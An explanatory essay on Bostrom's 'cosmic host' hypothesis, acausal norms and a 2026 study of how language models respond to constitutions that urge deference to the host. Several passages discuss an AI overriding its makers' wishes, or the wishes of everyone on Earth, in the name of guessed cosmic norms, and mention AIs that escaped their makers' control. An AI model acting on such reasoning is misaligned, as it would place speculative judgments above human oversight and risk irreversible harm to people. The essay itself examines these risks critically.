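The cosmic host is his name for whatever entities' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence, including any universes besides ours. He thinks a host probably exists, because any one of several things would be enough:

- We live in a simulation, and somebody runs it.
- The universe is infinite, or so large that it contains many advanced civilisations.
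- There are many other universes, as some theories of cosmic inflation predict.
- There is a god.
- Humans will one day build superintelligences that become a host themselves.

Bostrom's case for a cosmic host doesn't rely on aliens in the observable universe, where he thinks there are arguably none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's argument that aliens are rare is therefore not an objection to it.

The problem is that the list describes very different hosts. An infinite universe almost guarantees that advanced civilisations exist somewhere, but nearly all would be too far away ever to affect us. A simulator could end our world, but the evidence that one exists is much weaker. Someone can therefore be confident that a host exists but not that it could affect us.

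Bostrom also shows how the interpretation of quantum mechanics could affect the probability that we live in a simulation. Suppose a quantum event has an even chance of producing a simulator who runs a million copies of our history. If only one outcome happens, the probability is about 50 per cent. On the many-worlds interpretation both outcomes happen, and the self-sampling assumption then raises the probability to 99.9998 per cent. He adds that the expected number of simulated people is the same either way, so the difference may not matter to an agent with impartial aims.

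Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, argues in *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. A person could consistently hold both attitudes if life is so rare that humans are the first intelligent beings within reach, though in an infinite universe others would still have arisen earlier somewhere else.

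### Agreement without contact

The cosmic host need not have any shared norms. Bostrom allows that it could be anything from a single unified being to a crowd of powers in conflict. He suggests that advanced societies might converge on similar values as they learned more, or that norms might develop through contact, as they do among humans. Powers that never meet might also make acausal bargains, and even enemies might want the same arbitrator.

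*ECL Pilled Models Write Constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 study of language models, follows an essay by the same author that questions these steps. The essay identifies five assumptions in the argument, each dependent on the ones before it: that advanced aliens are rational in a sense we would recognise, that some can coordinate over great distances, that they have stable preferences about places they don't control, that some of those preferences give us reasons to act, and that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could discover them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about a third.

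The assumption about rationality is questionable. Animals can thrive by following simple rules suited to their surroundings, without human-like reasoning, and dolphins may have no radio telescopes because they don't need them. Even rational agents may have less in common than Bostrom's account of instrumental goals suggests. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found only weak tendencies towards shared behaviours such as keeping options open.

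Not every advanced civilisation would want to influence distant places. Some might stay at home, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe cooled and computing became more efficient. If most did either, the preferences of the few that sought distant influence would be less representative of advanced minds in general.

How norms formed would also affect what they covered. Two expanding powers that met could inspect each other's conduct at the border but not deep inside each other's territory, where a young species would probably be. A strong power might choose to influence its neighbours rather than conquer them because that takes less effort, but a rule that holds only because one side can impose it is domination rather than a norm. Powers that never met would need to reason alike to arrive at the same norms.

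That last possibility is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds (the "ECL" of the study's title). An agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose elsewhere. If its cooperation makes each of N others more likely to cooperate by ε, and each one's cooperation is worth b to it, cooperating is worthwhile when

Nεb > c,

where c is what it gives up. With a trillion others and ε of one in a billion, the expected benefit is a thousand times b. But N should include only agents whose reasoning resembles the agent's own, and for a truly alien mind ε may be zero.

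Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal Normalcy* that separate civilisations could reach common norms through proofs instead of simulating one another. He relies on a theorem called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and write □x for "x is provable". The lemma starts from the assumption that □(□x → x) → x, and derives x in six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
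2. □x → □(□x → x), because anyone with a proof of x can use line 1 to prove □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is now proved.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The assumption holds if every civilisation complies whenever it can prove that, if universal compliance is provable, it will happen. This avoids an endless regress of civilisations modelling one another's models. But each must already know that the others follow this rule, which strangers can't verify. The lemma also works for any norm, including one that lets the strong take whatever they like.

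Critch therefore needs another reason to expect a decent norm. He suggests that respect for boundaries would be widely acceptable, because cells, bodies and societies all depend on boundaries to exist. Under this norm, aliens would need our consent before they visited Earth or filled it with copies of themselves. This is a plausible candidate, though an expanding power might claim that Earth lies within its own boundaries.

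### Moral reasons and prudential reasons

Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons to respect cosmic norms. The prudential reasons concern what might happen to us, while the moral reasons would apply even if nobody could reward or punish us.

The prudential reasons for deference are easy to understand if we live in a simulation or will one day meet a stronger civilisation. They are less obvious if the host can never reach us, but Bostrom answers that it may control places we care about. For instance, we may care about animals everywhere, and a distant power might treat its own animals better if it predicts that we will do what it wants here. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* compares this indirect influence to a European power's influence in Asia. The comparison is imperfect because Europe and Asia can exchange ambassadors, while the distant power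 can only predict what we will do.

Bostrom gives three moral reasons for deferring to the host. Morality might consist partly of what the host's members agree on. We might owe them deference, as a guest does to the owner of a house. The host's members might also know more about right and wrong, since they surpass us in nearly every other kind of knowledge.

For the second, he imagines sharing a sleeping compartment with passengers who have all asked to keep the window open. You should respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to shut it. The example works because the passengers share your compartment and have told you what they want. A host beyond our reach is more like passengers on another train, who have said nothing. The argument from superior knowledge avoids this problem, but we have no direct access to what the host knows.

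Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen that cooperates, respects the host's preferences and doesn't insist on its own way. Cosmic norms might let it use some resources for its own purposes and give it some say over the norms themselves, but it shouldn't decide for itself how much. Its say would depend on how votes were allocated. Suppose a civilisation with one star meets a power that holds 30 million galaxies, the upper end of Hanson's range. The newcomer would have half the say if each civilisation got one vote, but about one part in 3 × 10¹⁸ if votes were allocated by energy.

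### Whether the host wants superintelligence

If the cosmic host can't act here directly, it depends on those who can. Humans know little about cosmic norms and control little beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could understand the norms better and do far more to carry them out, so Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build one. A quarrelsome AI might be worse for the host than no AI, but one fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

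He is much less sure about when the host would want it built.

| Claim | How firmly he makes it |
|---|---|
| A cosmic host exists | Probable |
| It has shared norms | Possible |
| If it has norms, we have reason to respect them | Firm |
| It wants us to build superintelligence | Possible, depending on the AI's character |
| A delay matters little in itself | Tentative |
| Most delays make it more likely that nobody ever builds one, which counts against them | Tentative |
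| An earlier AI would be more, or less, agreeable to the host | Very unclear |

He thinks a worldwide pause is more likely to become permanent than a pause by one developer. A developer with a year's lead that stops for six months to check its safety measures will have to restart or let its competitors catch up. A worldwide six-month moratorium could harden opinion and strengthen the agencies that enforce it. He fears permanent stagnation as well as extinction, because new technology could allow one faction to suppress dissent for good.

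The last row of the table could overturn the preference for speed. Suppose a cooperative AI would benefit the host as much as an uncooperative one would harm it. If humans are 99 per cent likely to build a superintelligence and it has a 60 per cent chance of being cooperative, the expected value to the host is 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.2. If a delay lowered the chance of building one to 95 per cent but raised the chance of cooperation to 70 per cent, the expected value would be 0.95 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.38. The host could well prefer the delay.

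Bostrom also suggests that the host might care less about an AI's goals than about whether its desire for resources has limits. Humans would much rather be certain of using one galaxy than have a one per cent chance of using a hundred, and a neighbour with such preferences is easy to satisfy. Engineers might find it easier to limit an AI's desire for resources than to align it fully with human wishes.

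### Guessing at the norms

The host's norms can guide us only if someone can find out what they are. Bostrom introduced the host in earlier notes on ethics, where he guessed that its norms include not harming things the host probably cares about, cooperating where everyone can gain, contributing resources and being modest. These sound like good manners on Earth, either because good manners really are universal or because humans looking for cosmic norms tend to find their own.

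Suppose that following a norm is worth B if we have understood it correctly, and does equal damage if the host wants the opposite. With probability p that the norm exists and k that we have read it the right way round, the expected benefit is

p(2k − 1)B.

If k is one half, being nearly certain that a norm exists is worthless. If p is 0.9 and k is 0.6, only 18 per cent of B remains. A superintelligence would probably have a higher k than we do, but more thinking can't replace evidence about who is out there.

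Ćirković and Katić argue that we have a moral duty to search for other intelligent beings, because some are likely to be better than us at moral reasoning and at acting on it. If we found such beings, their conduct would be better evidence of cosmic norms than anything we could work out on our own. Their advice would be harder to trust than their conduct, because a hostile sender like the one Turchin describes would also claim to be wise.

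An AI could be deceived without receiving a message. Bostrom once considered building an AI that would follow the instructions it believed an alien superintelligence would choose to send it. If the AI modelled a ruthless sender, following those instructions would do to it what Turchin's message does to a planet. Bostrom now puts more weight on keeping options open, and suggests saving resources until we hear from the host directly or come closer to its level of knowledge. But he allows that the host might want something from us before then.

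### The weak, and harm in the host's name

Powerful civilisations would probably have the most influence over any cosmic norms. Bostrom accepts this in his earlier notes, but points out that human societies have developed norms that protect the weak, sometimes through compassion and sometimes because one faction of the elite needed wider support. Both could happen among civilisations. But a young species would have little to offer a faction unless its resources or future AI mattered to somebody.

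Cosmic norms also share a weakness with Alexander's bargain, because a power that is sure it is the strongest has little reason to cooperate. A reader of *Acausal Normalcy* sees no reason why powers' uncertainty about their rank should fully offset this. If it doesn't, the norms would favour what stronger powers want.

Even kind norms might not favour humans. A host that gave equal weight to all suffering might care more about farm animals or digital minds than about us. Bostrom himself raises the possibility that the host would prefer us to fail to align our own AIs. This might be so if most of its members are AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such accidents usually produce the same goal. An AI that respected this preference could disregard the wishes of everyone on Earth.

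Bostrom objects to caring only about humans and to insisting on our own norms at all costs, but he doesn't endorse harming humans. Still, an AI willing to switch itself off for the host's sake might reason the same way about its makers, and nothing in the draft rules that out. The danger is greatest when the AI is confident in its guess about cosmic norms and can't reverse what it does. Its builders could reduce the danger by giving such guesses very little weight at first, and by forbidding irreversible harm to humans based on them alone.

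### How language models respond

*ECL Pilled Models Write Constitutions for ASI* tests whether current models can adopt the attitude Bostrom recommends. The project started with 37 principles based on an early version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave. Six language-model delegates proposed amendments to each principle. The project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School and a representative of the host. Another step combined the amendments into constitutions based on either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance that the host exists.

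The author then gave models from several companies thirty scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each, a model could favour human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's preferences. Each model answered with and without a constitution in its prompt, usually over three runs.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 18 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent constitution raised this to 35 per cent, and the 10 per cent version cut it by 15 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose only 3 points, from 7 to 10 per cent, with the 90 per cent version. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare less often, but mostly shifted towards reducing suffering. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which already tended to choose reducing suffering, became less likely to choose the host's preferences. Almost every model usually ranked the host's preferences last.

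Three runs give ninety answers, so Gemini's rise is about fifteen answers and Opus 4.6's is about three. Repeated answers to the same scenario are also not independent, and other language models largely wrote the scenarios and constitutions.

The most informative result came from a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and covered only what policy an agent should want all similar agents to follow. It moved Gemini 3 Pro 25 points towards the host, more than the version about the host did, and moved its successor, 3.1 Pro, 26 points. This suggests Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to talk of aliens. But this shorter constitution also lacked the host version's absolute priority on preventing severe suffering, which may explain part of the difference.

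That priority changed some models' answers in a scenario where trillions of simulated agents suffered intensely. Several models that had chosen the host without a constitution chose to prevent the suffering when given the 90 per cent version. One version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 gave the argument that tolerating such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation. An explicit limit can therefore restrain deference, at least in a written test.

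A panel discussion showed a more basic problem. Gemini 3 Pro, under the 10 per cent constitution, claimed that the document expressed 90 per cent confidence in the host, and in one run it accused the other models of inventing text that was in fact real. The author couldn't reproduce the error later. Still, a good cosmic citizen would have to infer unwritten norms, and here the model misread a written one.

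### Order or fear

One transcript includes Gemini's objection that Bostrom's proposal bets humanity's future on the hypothesis that "the universe is a polite society". An AI trained to expect cooperation might reveal its location to attackers if the universe is a dark forest. But Bostrom recommends humility, not broadcasting, and most of the models' discussions ended in favour of silence and slow expansion.

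The dark forest and the cosmic host both begin with distant agents who predict one another's choices, but the predictions lead to pre-emptive strikes in the dark forest and to restraint in the cosmic host. A young civilisation might behave in much the same way under either, staying quiet and provoking nobody. If a strong power found a weak one, however, Bostrom's citizen would respect whatever protection the norms gave the weak, while a frightened power in the dark forest would attack if it expected to succeed.

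Astronomers could in principle see whether an old power attacks other civilisations. If a civilisation began to broadcast 1,000 light-years from the old power, weapons travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach it 11,000 years later. If it had survived 100,000 years of broadcasting, the old power was evidently not striking everyone it found. If loud civilisations fell silent one after another, with delays that matched their distances from a single point, fear or hostility would be the better explanation.

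Neither observation would settle whether the host exists. Powers beyond our horizon, which we would never see, could keep perfect order among themselves even if our own region were a dark forest. A broadcaster's survival also wouldn't show whether its neighbour respected a norm or merely feared witnesses, unless we knew how the neighbour behaves when it is sure nobody is watching.
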